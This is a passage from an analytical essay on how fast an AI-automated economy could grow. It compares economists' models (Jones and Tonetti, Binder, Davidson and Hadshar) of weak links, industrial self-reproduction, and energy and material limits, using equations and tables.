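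In the second scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where their lead over people has widened by 9.5 percentage points a year. Growth passes 6% in 2030 and approaches 10% in 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060 unless some essential tasks always require people. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) presents newer runs in which growth in this scenario climbs to 13%. The simulated economy already grows by 4.2% in 2020, its first year, which is about twice the actual rate. The dates are therefore best read as years since a jump in growth that has not yet appeared in the statistics.

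Jones and Tonetti also varied whether machines can eventually do every task. If people must always do the last 3% of tasks, growth eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the assumed rate at which people get better at their work. If machines can do everything, growth explodes. In the business-as-usual scenario, the two futures look the same for the next 75 years, so we couldn't tell from data over that period which one the economy is heading for.

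The long-run result depends on a number, Φ, that measures how strongly growth feeds back on itself, much like *β* + *r* in the growth models where AI replaces labour. Above 1, growth explodes. Below 1, and if machines never quite finish taking over the remaining tasks, growth per person settles at

*g* = Φ*n* / (1 − Φ),

where *n* is population growth. The business-as-usual scenario has a Φ of 0.95 and population growth of 1%, so its long-run growth rate is 0.95/0.05, or 19% a year. With a Φ of 0.9 it would be 9%. The economy approaches these rates so slowly that the difference hardly matters this century.

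In the computer scenario, Φ is about 2.06. The simple hyperbolic equation, with the same feedback and a starting rate of 4.2%, reaches infinity in about 23 years. The full model takes about 40 years because people still have to do some slow tasks along the way. Jones and Tonetti thus disagree with Davidson, and with Erdil and Besiroglu, mostly about timing. Jones writes that automating intelligence may well speed up growth, but only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

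### Nordhaus's search for early signs

Another way to judge the timing is to look for signs that explosive growth has begun, as the economist William Nordhaus did in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). In his model, growth explodes if computing can replace other inputs easily enough, and the signs would include a rising capital share of income and accelerating productivity growth. Most of the signs he tested for were missing, and the few trends in the predicted direction were slow. He concluded that a singularity was not near.

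Newer figures are mixed. Jones and Tonetti find that capital's share of US business income rose from 33% in 2000 to 42% in 2023, as Nordhaus's model would require. But the share earned by computers fell, and Philippon's *Additive Growth* finds an additive pattern in productivity, which is the opposite of acceleration. Tests like these can detect a change only after it is large enough to affect national statistics, so they are poor evidence about what newer AI systems will do, though decent evidence that computers had not started a growth explosion by about 2023.

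### Moving people to the slow tasks

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks a few hard-to-automate tasks would matter much less than the weak-link argument suggests. As Binder (2026) points out in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, workers whose tasks are automated can move to the tasks that remain. If people still have to do one task in twenty, production can grow 20-fold before it needs more workers.

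His reply holds even in the worst case for growth, an elasticity of 0, where every unit of output needs a fixed amount of every task. Putting twenty times as many people on each remaining task then allows twenty times the output. If the elasticity is higher, firms can also use more of what machines have made abundant. Together, these effects mean that unlimited output on 95% of tasks raises total output 72-fold at an elasticity of 0.3 and 400-fold at 0.5.

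But people can't always move into the slow tasks. A displaced accountant would need years of training to rewire a building, and the economy would be growing quickly in the meantime. Adding workers also doesn't create land or minerals, which Conversable Economist lists among the possible limits, or shorten a medical trial that has to follow patients for five years.

A 20-fold rise is also little more than four doublings. These would take about a century at 3% annual growth, but Binder projects that physical output could double about every year, in which case they would take a bit over four years. By then, he writes, "we will probably have worked out how to automate those final tasks." This is a guess, and self-driving cars give some reason to doubt it. Jones notes that more than twenty years have passed since the robot car race that the US defence research agency DARPA held in 2005. But Binder's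 scenario has far more intelligent labour available to solve such problems. If his guess is wrong, output would still be 20 times larger, and further growth would depend on making people more productive at the remaining tasks.

### Work that growth can do without

Binder also argues that many of the tasks people may keep doing, such as babysitting and singing, don't affect how fast factories can expand. He accepts that human services will become expensive relative to manufactured goods, but says this doesn't stop physical production from growing.

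Pascual Restrepo's *We Won't Be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which AI can do all valuable work if it has enough computing power. It makes a similar distinction between bottleneck work, which growth cannot continue without, and supplementary work, which is everything else. Repairing power lines would presumably be bottleneck work, and performing live music would be supplementary. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. Output then grows with computing power. Wages end up equal to the cost of the computing needed to do the same work, and labour's share of income falls toward zero.

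Restrepo's results differ from Jones and Tonetti's because the two models rest on different assumptions. In Jones and Tonetti's production function, every task is essential, so any task left to people forever eventually limits growth. Restrepo assumes that growth can continue without some tasks and that machines can do all the others. In his model, human work can survive without slowing growth, but this isn't evidence that machines will master the bottleneck tasks, because he assumes they can.

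Whether singing and babysitting limit growth also depends on which kind of output is measured. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold rise in goods with no change in services leaves people only about twice as well off, because they value the scarce services so highly. That economy could still build a hundred times as many power stations or drones. Coey (2025) makes the general point that AI could transform broad sectors of the economy even if total growth is slow. The weak-link model is therefore a much better argument against explosive growth in GWP than against explosive growth in industry, unless industry itself needs the slow tasks.

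### How soon machines could do the last tasks

Jones and Tonetti suggest that people will likely be needed for several decades to do work such as helping a patient with dementia through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate business deal and playing professional sports. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that the economy needs in order to grow. It also forecasts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario.

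One can accept the model but dispute the rate of automation. The historical data cover single-purpose machines, whereas newer AI systems can apply what they learn in one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from such systems. The elasticity would also stop mattering for labour once machines could do every essential job.

These are reasonable objections to extrapolating the old rate, but the evidence for the new rate is weaker. Bayesian Investor relies mainly on METR's finding that AI systems can complete increasingly long tasks, and claims that the trend will carry over to physical work. But METR's tasks are mostly software work, which is easy to practise and check on a computer, unlike wiring an old building. Bayesian Investor argues that robots now mainly need more data, more computing power and ordinary hardware engineering,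 and expects general-purpose robots around the end of the decade. Even then, the blogger expects some weak links to remain, more likely energy supply than human labour.

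## Self-reproducing industry: output doubling in about a year

*The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 1* (Damon Binder, 2026) estimates that fully automated industry could build a second set of its mines, factories and power stations in about a year with present production methods, or about two years if people consume part of the output. Binder calculates this from government records of what each US industry needs to make its products, without using a historical trend or an assumption about the pace of invention.

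### A two-industry economy

Binder's main source is the US input-output tables, which list what every industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output analysis in the 1930s. According to Binder, Leontief used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points. The US government still surveys businesses for these tables every five years, and the latest set covers 2017. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry owns.

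Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, and free robots do all the work. Its tables might look like this:

| | For $1 of steel a year | For $1 of machines a year |
|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | none | $0.50 |
| Machines in place | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Machines that wear out each year | $0.20 | $0.10 |

The economy has $200 million of machines, half in steel mills and half in machine factories. In a year the mills make $50 million of steel, just enough for the factories to make $100 million of machines. Of these, $20 million replace worn-out machines. The other $80 million go to new mills and factories, so the economy grows at a continuous rate of 40% a year and doubles every 1.7 years.

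No other mix of the same machines grows as fast. If $150 million of them were in steel mills, the factories could make only $50 million of new machines a year. Growth would start at 15%, with two-thirds of the mills' capacity idle.

The 40% is this economy's Von Neumann growth rate, the fastest rate at which it can expand with given production methods if it reinvests all its output. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to calculate this rate for any number of industries. The output of each industry has to cover three uses:

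*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

Here *x* lists the output of each industry. *A* gives the goods that industries use up per dollar of output, *D* the replacements for worn-out capital, and *B* the equipment and buildings they need in place. The last term is the new capital required for growth at rate *g*. The Von Neumann rate is the highest *g* at which output can cover all three uses.

### How many hours the plants run

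Binder solved this equation for the 398 industries in the 2017 tables. He counted the $27 trillion of equipment and buildings that private firms own, plus about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power networks that industry also depends on. The result varies with how many hours plants run, because a factory that runs twice as long makes twice as much with the same equipment. He gives continuously compounded rates as decimals, so 0.85 means 85% a year.

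| Plant use, with free labour | Continuous rate | Annual rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 84% | 14 months |
| Full production in existing shifts | 0.77 | 116% | 11 months |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 134% | 10 months |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 297% | 6 months |

Emergency use means every plant runs around the clock, as in a wartime mobilisation, but still stops for maintenance and cooling. The 168-hour case allows no stops, so it is a theoretical maximum. Binder expects a robot-run economy to fall between the two. He assumes machines wear out at the same rate however long they run. If wear instead rose in proportion to output, the growth rate at emergency use would be only about 0.025 lower.

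Using coarser data, Binder found growth rates in other industrial countries similar to those in the United States. At current plant use, they ranged from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, which correspond to doubling times of one to two years. He excluded higher figures for Britain and Ireland because of problems in their data.

### From 0.85 to 0.32

Free labour and total reinvestment are both unrealistic, so Binder adds the missing costs one at a time. These are his results for emergency plant use:

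| Costs included | Continuous rate | Annual rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with free labour | 0.85 | 134% | 10 months |
| Robots and computers | 0.79 | 120% | 11 months |
| Costlier mining and energy | 0.70 | 101% | 12 months |
| Construction delays | 0.59 | 80% | 14 months |
| Consumption | 0.32 | 38% | 26 months |

Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 in mass production, because its parts resemble those of a car. Current humanoid robots cost several times as much. A $30,000 robot that works nearly all 8,760 hours of the year at $30 an hour does about $260,000 of work, so it pays for itself in six weeks.

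Its computing is cheaper still, at $3,300 for each worker replaced. Binder uses the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 calculations a second are enough to match a human brain. On that estimate, a $425,000 server, with its share of the building and power supply, can replace about 130 workers. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed the same amount of computation but arrived at $15,000 per worker. Hardware prices are nearly the same in both estimates, but Binder accounts for people working only about 2,000 hours a year, so hardware that matches one brain can replace more than four workers.

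A robot also does the work of about four people, so the equipment to replace one manual worker costs about $11,000, compared with $70,000 a year in pay. This is why the growth rate falls only from 0.85 to 0.79. If robots cost ten times as much and needed ten times the computing, the growth rate would fall to 0.46, and output would double every 18 months. But Carlsmith's plausible range for computing spans a factor of 10,000, so a tenfold increase doesn't cover the worst case. In an online reply under the name djbinder, Binder accepted that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth a lot, though he expected those costs to fall quickly.

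As industry uses up the best deposits, mines and wells need more equipment for the same output. Binder assumes they need twice as much, which lowers the rate to 0.70. He assumes this also covers a switch from fossil fuels to renewable power, but his own calculations suggest that such a switch would lower the rate further. The rate at this step is 0.50 with only nuclear power at projected 2030 costs, and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. An economy that gave up fossil fuels would double about every 17 or 18 months, even before accounting for construction delays and consumption.

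**Construction delays.** Steel and machines in a half-built factory produce nothing, and this delay reduces growth more when the economy is growing faster. Binder assumes an average wait of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Because materials arrive throughout construction, a six-month average corresponds to about a year of building. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. An average wait of two years for structures, which corresponds to four years of building, would by itself cut the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

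**Consumption.** Binder uses a standard formula for how quickly an economy grows if people choose the best balance between consuming now and having more later:

*g* = (*r* − *ρ*) / *θ*.

Here *r* is the Von Neumann rate after the earlier deductions. The discount rate, *ρ*, measures how much less people value future consumption, whether from impatience or because a catastrophe might prevent it, and *θ* measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. With *ρ* at 10% and *θ* at 1.5, the formula gives (0.59 − 0.10) / 1.5 ≈ 0.33, which matches Binder's 0.32 apart from rounding.

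People would then reinvest a little over half of what remains after replacing worn-out capital, far more than they do today. Binder notes that estimates of *θ* range from about 1 to 2. Output would double every 17 months if *θ* is 1 and every 34 months if it is 2. Consumption therefore makes the biggest difference of the four, and we can't tell from production data how large it will be.

### Why the same factories grow so slowly today

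Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, according to Binder, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. In the two-industry economy, the equivalent would be to exchange $72 million of the $80 million of new machines for consumer goods, which would leave growth of 4%.

Reinvesting more would do little good today, because extra factories would have nobody to staff them.

Today's mix of industries is also very different from the one that would grow fastest, which consists mostly of industries that build other industries. Machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of output to 17%, construction from 4.7% to nearly 20%, and basic metals from 0.6% to nearly 7%. Robots and data centres together would make up only about 2%.

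The annual doubling therefore applies to this industrial economy, and only once it has the right mix. Binder doesn't convert the doubling into GDP, because prices would change too much for GDP to mean what it means now.

### Four years to double electricity, then two more

In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 2* (2026), Binder simulates how the present US economy could change its mix of industries. A planner decides which industries to expand, but has to keep consumption at its present level so that living standards don't fall. The simulation uses 71 broad sectors because the full 398 would take too long to compute.

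Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because today's output is tiny compared with what fast growth requires. Utilities, mainly electricity, expand most slowly of the industries that growth depends on, because they already make up a large part of the economy and power stations need a lot of capital per dollar of output. Binder uses utilities to measure the economy's overall size, since everything else needs power.

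At current plant use, utilities double after 4.3 years, again 1.9 years later, and a third time 1.5 years after that. Running plants around the clock shortens the first doubling to 2.4 years, but construction delays lengthen it. With around-the-clock operation, an average delay of half a year, and half of output saved, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second another 2.3. If people save only 30% of output, roughly the present gross rate, and the delay is a full year, the first doubling takes nearly seven years.

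Saving more speeds up growth only until the savings rate reaches about 70%. Beyond that, the limit is how fast the machinery and construction industries can expand. Tearing down existing buildings for their materials would speed up the first doubling by a few months at most. The country has about $50 trillion of buildings and equipment, but much of it is housing, shops and hospitals, which people still need and which would make poor factories.

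Robot-run industry could also grow from a very small start. In a simpler calculation, Binder supposes that investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into an autonomous industrial sector that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13%, and in about twelve if they invest 0.1%. The difference is only seven years because a sector that doubles about every year grows about 130-fold in that time. A country that invested little would therefore delay fast growth much more than reduce it, provided that the small sector could buy everything it needed.

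The simulation probably overstates growth in the early years. Its planner knows from the first day which industries to expand, whereas investors would have to find out, and working robots are available as soon as factories can make them. Binder acknowledges that the first automated building projects could take longer than later ones. He also points out that firms would probably have built many more robots and machine factories before full automation arrived, which would make early growth faster than in the simulation.

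### Removing the offices and bringing back old steel mills

Part 1 keeps every production method as it was in 2017, apart from replacing workers with robots and computers. But firms chose those methods when labour was expensive and interest rates were low. In *The AI Industrial Explosion — Part 3* (2026), Binder estimates how fast industry could grow if it changed its methods without inventing anything new.

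Binder first replaces the two average construction delays with separate estimates for each industry, which assume that every project matches the fastest building times on record and never waits for permits. This gives a growth rate of 0.68 with 2017 methods. He then removes buildings, equipment and services that exist only because people work in industry, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This change, the one he is most confident in, raises the rate to 0.88.

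The other changes are less certain:

- **Better management.** AI could bring average factories closer to the productivity of the best ones. Binder assumes that it could close about a third of the gap.
- **Cheaper, shorter-lived equipment.** A machine that lasts 30 years is a good investment when the economy grows slowly. If output doubles every year, the economy becomes a billion times larger during the machine's life, so nearly all its useful years come when it hardly matters. A cheaper machine that wears out sooner would be better.
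- **More workers per machine.** Binder estimates that robots and computers could replace a worker at about 8% of the present wage. Factories could then use many more workers and fewer labour-saving machines.

With all four changes, the growth rate reaches 1.28 to 1.41. The upper figure depends on assumed limits to how cheaply firms could build each kind of equipment. Binder took those limits from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, without measurements to support them.

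With abundant robot labour, some older production methods would again be the cheapest. A steel mill in 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but needed less equipment per ton. Binder finds that the US economy's Von Neumann growth rate, assuming free labour, has more than halved since then, because technical progress raised output per worker mostly by giving each worker more machines, which increased the capital needed per unit of output.

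He used a computer to find the cheapest method for each product in US tables for 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare across at least some of these years.

| Production methods | Continuous rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 methods with fast construction | 0.68 | 12 months |
| The same, without capital and services for human workers | 0.88 | 9 months |
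| The same, with older methods for the most comparable products | 1.12 | 7 months |
| 2017 methods with all four changes | 1.28–1.41 | about 6 months |
| Older methods for all 97 industries, with three of the changes | 1.69–1.84 | 4.5–5 months |

The last row omits the shift to more workers per machine because older methods already include it. Binder's central estimate is a rate between 1 and 2, or a doubling time of four to eight months. It leaves out consumption and the rising cost of mining. Applying the same consumption formula as before lowers the range to about 0.6 to 1.3, so output doubles every six and a half to fourteen months.

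Construction delays prevent these improvements from adding up in full. If new capital takes *τ* years to come into use, growth in a simple one-industry economy follows

*g* = *r*e^(−*gτ*),

where *r* is the growth rate without delays. With a half-year delay, raising *r* from 0.8 to 1.6 raises actual growth only from about 0.6 to 0.98. Better factories therefore eventually matter less than quicker construction. This makes Binder's assumption about permits important. If permits still took a year, much of the gain from cheaper equipment would disappear.

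### Davidson and Hadshar's robot doubling time

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar estimate a doubling time of about a year. They divide the growth of automated industry into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example by watching their work through phone cameras and giving advice. In the second, robots run whole factories and build more robots. In the third, very small machines build things at the atomic scale.

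For the first stage they estimate a one-time gain in physical output of about tenfold. Better guidance makes workers twice as productive, better management makes firms three times as productive, and office workers who lose their jobs to AI move into manual work, doubling the manual workforce. The threefold gain from management seems optimistic, since it requires the average firm to match today's top firms. Binder's assumption implies a gain of little more than 10% from the same effect.

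Output would double about once a year in the second stage, a rate Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways. The first compares factories' output with their capital. In 2022, US manufacturers had $5.40 of physical capital for every $2.60 of value they added, so they would need about two years to add as much value as their capital is worth. The cost of robots and the time needed to build factories would slow the doubling, but running plants day and night would speed it up. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI management to make production another two to four times faster, which would bring the doubling time to a year or less.

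The second method calculates how soon a robot could pay for another robot. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked three times as many hours and did twice as much per hour would do $240,000 of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

But this price assumes that the factory's cost is spread over many years of production. If a factory normally pays for itself over ten years and the robot population has to double in one, each robot has to cover ten times as much of the factory's cost. Building factories in weeks would also be extremely expensive. These two problems raise the estimated doubling time to between one and two years. Cheaper design and management then lower it to about a year, because the robot's price currently includes the pay of the people who do that work.

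Davidson and Hadshar's agreement with Binder is only limited support, because Binder and a colleague suggested their first method and they give their second less weight. They also call their work a rough research note. Binder's estimate is stronger because his tables include the mines, power stations and builders that factories depend on, while their first method covers only manufacturing.

Davidson and Hadshar go further than Binder and expect self-building robots to multiply faster as they become cheaper to make. The world's robot population last doubled in six years. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they estimate that the population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. If it took three doublings each time, and the first doubling took a year, the first three would take three years, the next three a year and a half, and so on. These times add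 up to six years, so this is another curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. The acceleration would have to end when factories could not get any faster. Davidson and Hadshar put that limit at doubling times of days or weeks, based on how quickly animals reproduce.

### Dollars instead of tons

Binder needs the tons of steel a factory uses, but the tables record the dollars it spends on steel. For a single product with one price, this doesn't affect the growth rate. If steel in the two-industry economy cost 50% more, $1 of machines would contain $0.75 of steel, but $1 of steel would need only $1.33 of machines. The two changes cancel out, so the growth rate is still 40%.

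Each industry in the tables makes many products, which is a problem because a fast-growing economy needs some of them far more than others. A dollar spent on machinery might buy part of a machine tool, which such an economy needs much more, or part of an air conditioner. The equipment data are coarser still, with about 70 industries instead of 398. Binder can check part of this effect by varying the level of detail. At current plant use and with free labour, 398 industries give a rate of 0.61, 71 give 0.57, and 45 give 0.54, so combining industries seems to lower the estimate slightly. The check can't detect a scarce product that even the most detailed table combines with common ones.

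Leontief's success with steel is also only modest support for Binder's use of the tables. Leontief projected demand five years ahead for an economy much like the one in his data, while Binder applies the tables to an economy where machinery's share of output is 16 times as large. Binder also assumes that new factories would need the same inputs per dollar of output as the old ones.

### If some work still needs people

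Binder applies the weak-link argument in its strictest form, assuming that none of an industry's inputs can substitute for another (an elasticity of 0). Growth is still fast because industry can build more of every input in the calculation, including workers.

The result therefore depends on fully automating the whole supply chain, from mining to the repair of power lines. Binder argues that economists who predict slow growth are really predicting that full automation won't happen, which he calls a claim about technology rather than economics. This fairly describes much of the disagreement. If some work still needed people, his growth rates would hold only until industry ran out of workers to do it.

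He also assumes that the research needed to create these AI systems and robots is already complete, so the doubling time can't be used to estimate when fast growth would start.

### Whether chips would hold up the rest

Critics have suggested that production of advanced computer chips could slow growth in the rest of industry, because chip factories are complex, take years to build, and depend on specialised equipment that very few firms can make. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital that industry would need, even if computing costs far more than he expects. If chip factories take a long time to build, he argues, the economy can compensate by building more of them at once.

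His reply works for an economy that already has the right mix of industries, because by definition it has enough chip factories. It is less convincing for the first few years, when the shortage would arise. A part can be a tiny share of total cost and still stop production if it runs short, and more spending can't immediately supply engineers or machines that take years to train or build. The simulation in Part 2 can't show whether chips would run short, because its 71 sectors combine advanced chips with other electronics. Binder said he was sceptical of a chip shortage but had not examined it in detail, and that a larger sector could hide one.

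### Possible growth and likely growth

The Effective Altruism Forum repost of Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, adds another criticism, that Binder shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. This is true of the central calculation. A Von Neumann rate is the fastest growth that given production methods allow, so actual growth with those methods could be slower but not faster. Binder still calls his figure conservative because AI would probably also improve the methods.

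He argues this is likely mainly because firms and countries would compete, and those that reinvested most would soon outproduce the others. After two years at a rate of 0.80, a country that reinvested everything would produce about twice as much as one that started equal but reinvested only half.

Without that pressure, growth could be much slower even after full automation. An economy that ran on solar power and batteries would have a rate of 0.45, but this would fall to roughly 0.3 if new structures took an average of two years to come into use. If people also valued consumption highly, with *θ* at 2 and *ρ* at 10%, the rate would fall to about 0.1, and output would double about every seven years. That would be faster than the world economy has ever grown for a sustained period, but well below the 30% a year that counts as explosive growth.

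## Energy, heat and materials: physical limits on speed and size

In Binder's calculations, growth slows when industry switches to solar power, because today's panels take a long time to produce the energy used to make them. Better designs could shorten that time enough for the energy supply to double in weeks. But if output doubled every two weeks, as in Hanson's extrapolation, and energy use kept pace, within half a year the economy would need all the sunlight the Earth absorbs. Physics therefore seems to allow very fast growth on Earth, but only for a short time.

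### Energy payback time

An energy system's payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into building it. Suppose that making and installing a solar panel takes 500 kilowatt-hours and the panel produces 500 kilowatt-hours a year. Its payback time is one year. If all its electricity goes into making more panels, the stock of panels grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year and doubles in a little over eight months. The general rule is

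*g* ≤ 1 / *T*,

where *g* is the continuous growth rate and *T* is the payback time. The doubling time can't be shorter than about 0.69 times the payback time. Growth is slower if some of the electricity goes to homes and other industries.

The time a solar panel takes to generate the energy used to make it limits the whole economy, because every industry uses energy. Output can outgrow the energy supply for a while if people use energy more efficiently, but cheaper robots or better software alone won't shorten that time.

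Other industries have payback times too, measured in their own products. For steel mills, the payback time is how long they take to make the steel for an equal amount of new capacity, including the steel in everything that supplies that capacity. In the fourth part of his series, Binder calculates payback times from the US input-output tables, again assuming that robots and computers replace workers and that plants run around the clock.

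| Industry | Payback with today's fuels | Payback with solar electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Electric power | 30 days | 1.6 years |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |

Solar power's payback time of 1.6 years means that a solar-powered economy could not double in less than 13 months. Doubling would take at least 17 months, because every industry would have to expand at once. With today's fuels the economy could double in about seven months, but carbon dioxide emissions would be enormous. Even if energy were free, doubling would still take five and a half months, because steel and machine tools would then limit growth.

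### A solar system that pays back in ten days

Most of the material in today's solar panels is there to help them survive 25 years of weather. Because fast growth favours cheaper, shorter-lived equipment, Binder designs a panel that lasts one year. It is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. The film contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very well. Each layer is half a thousandth of a millimetre thick.

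A sunny site receives an average of 200 watts per square metre over day and night. At 25% efficiency, and with a fifth of the output lost to dust, heat and wiring, the film delivers 40 watts. Making a square metre takes 4.1 million joules, so the film pays back its own energy in

4,100,000 / 40 ≈ 102,000 seconds,

or 28 hours. Cables, converters, batteries and power lines make the complete system much slower.

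| Distance to the user | Payback without storage | Payback with storage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

The storage is a battery that charges by turning iron ore into iron and discharges by letting the iron rust. It returns only about 55% of the energy put into it, but iron ore is almost free. At long distances, storage shortens the payback time because the power line no longer has to carry the midday peak, which would require about 2.5 times as much metal. In the 1,000 km system with storage, the line accounts for more than half the energy needed to build the system, so moving factories closer to the panels would help more than improving the panels.

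### Adding the factories

Payback estimates usually spread the energy used to build a factory over several decades of operation, much as Davidson and Hadshar spread the factory's cost when pricing robots. But with steady growth at a continuous rate *g*, the average age of factories is only 1/*g*.

An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 trillion joules to build. Producing the aluminium it makes in about 16 days takes the same amount of energy. Spread over decades, the energy used to build the cell hardly matters, but if the average cell is only 19 days old, construction adds more than 80% to the energy needed for each tonne of aluminium.

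Binder makes this calculation for 36 processes. Growth of the energy system then satisfies

*gT* + *g*²*Q* = 1,

where *Q* measures the energy tied up in factories. For the 1,000 km system with storage, *T* is 10.4 days and *Q* is 154 days squared, so *g* is about 5.4% a day. The system doubles in 13 days, compared with seven if factories took no energy to build. Allowing for the time needed to process materials and build the factories lengthens this to 16 days.

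The shortest doubling time in Binder's four main designs ranges from about ten days to a month, even with delays of up to twelve days at every step of the supply chain. If factories are as energy-intensive as today's and there are no delays, the shortest doubling time is 32 days.

In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI (Part 1)*, Shulman, a researcher, reaches a similar figure with a rougher estimate. According to studies he cites, the best panels in equatorial deserts already generate as much energy as it took to make them in about two-thirds of a year. The cost of solar panels has also fallen from about $1,800 per watt in the 1950s to about $1 now. He argues that another tenfold improvement would allow energy production to double in about a month.

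Neither estimate shows that the whole economy could grow this fast. Binder thinks robots, vehicles and chips might be slower to expand than energy because they need longer supply chains and more advanced manufacturing. His design also assumes decades of engineering progress. A catalyst in the battery has to last a year, but in tests it has run for only hundreds of hours. Claude estimated the construction times, which are two to three weeks for most plants and up to five for an aluminium smelting cell. The calculation is good evidence that energy does not rule out doubling in weeks, but it is weak evidence about growth in the first years after the transition, when industry would still have today's panels and factories.

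### The minimum energy in materials

Engineers can shorten the payback time by using less material or by making each kilogram with less energy. But thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for making each material. Making iron from ore, for example, requires separating iron atoms from oxygen atoms. Chemists calculate the minimum from the Gibbs free energy, which measures how much useful work a chemical change requires or could provide.

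| Material | Present energy use, megajoules per kg | Theoretical minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Aluminium | 76 | 29 |
| Steel | 13 | 6.6 |
| Polyethylene | 28 | 17.5 |
| Copper | 37 | below zero |

The gaps look larger than they are because the present figures include heat lost in power stations. The best iron and aluminium plants are already within a factor of about two of the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely narrowed the gap. Copper's minimum is below zero because its ore contains sulphur, which releases energy when it reacts with oxygen. Mining copper still takes a lot of energy because about 200 tonnes of rock must be processed for each tonne of metal.

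Even if perfect chemistry brought every material in the 1,000 km system to its theoretical minimum, the payback time would fall by only about two-thirds, from 10.4 days to 3.4. Using less material has helped more, but panels must still be thick enough to absorb light and cables thick enough to carry current.

### How fast living things reproduce

Organisms can double much faster than industry does. Shulman notes that cyanobacteria, which live on sunlight, can double in as little as 12 hours, and that duckweed, a small floating plant, takes a couple of days. Davidson and Hadshar, whose note for Forethought put the fastest doubling time for robots at days or weeks, give more weight to animals with brains, because machines that rebuild an economy would have to do more than copy themselves. In warm conditions, a fruit fly becomes an adult in a week, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day,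 so two flies could become about 200 in eight days. Rats take about six weeks to double.

Davidson and Hadshar also checked whether the Earth could support enough robots for their doubling time to become that short. With 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet, 10^14 humanoid robots could run on 100 watts each, about a billion times as many as people have ever built. If robots became easier to make at the rates seen in other industries, their doubling time would fall to between a few days and less than a second by the time there were that many. That range is too wide to add much to the evidence from fruit flies.

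Some readers thought days or weeks was too slow. They argued that evolution need not have produced the fastest possible reproducer, just as the cheetah does not set a speed limit for vehicles. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, from the If Anyone Builds It website on the dangers of superintelligence, describes how ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins, can follow a huge variety of genetic instructions. Bacteria and porcupines have almost the same ribosomes, and the proteins they make can build other materials, such as bone. A fast-growing organism might therefore be redesigned to build things very unlike itself.

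Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Shulman for 80,000 Hours, raised the opposite objection. Larger and more complicated organisms tend to reproduce more slowly, and human populations grow by only about 4% a year even in very good conditions. Shulman accepted that the trend is real. An industrial economy is more complicated than a fly, and it has to mine and refine its own materials, whereas a fly starts with ready-made food.

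Living things prove that very fast self-reproduction is physically possible, but they are weak evidence about machines made of steel and silicon because algae, for instance, don't have to send electricity across a continent. Binder argues that even advanced nanotechnology, which would build machines at the atomic scale, would take weeks to double if it had to store power overnight and transmit it over long distances. If it could use power where it was collected, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

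### How many doublings are left

World energy use is 633 exajoules a year, or about 20 terawatts (TW), according to *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026). The Earth intercepts about 173,000 TW of sunlight and reflects about 30% of it, so it absorbs about 120,000 TW. That is 6,000 times present energy use, which would have to double about 12.6 times to reach it.

| Limit | Multiple of present energy use | Doublings | Time at 3% growth | Time at yearly doubling | Time at two-week doubling |
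|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight | 60 | 5.9 | 140 years | 6 years | 12 weeks |
| Binder's solar film on all land | 300 | 8.2 | 190 years | 8 years | 16 weeks |
| All absorbed sunlight | 6,000 | 12.6 | 295 years | 13 years | 25 weeks |
| The Sun's entire output | 19 trillion | 44 | 1,030 years | 44 years | 20 months |

These times assume that energy use grows as fast as output. In *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times present energy use. This is half the figure for absorbed sunlight, so growth would reach the limit only one doubling sooner. If industry collected just 5–10% of incoming sunlight, as Shulman suggests, each person would still have about a million watts, compared with 2,400 now.

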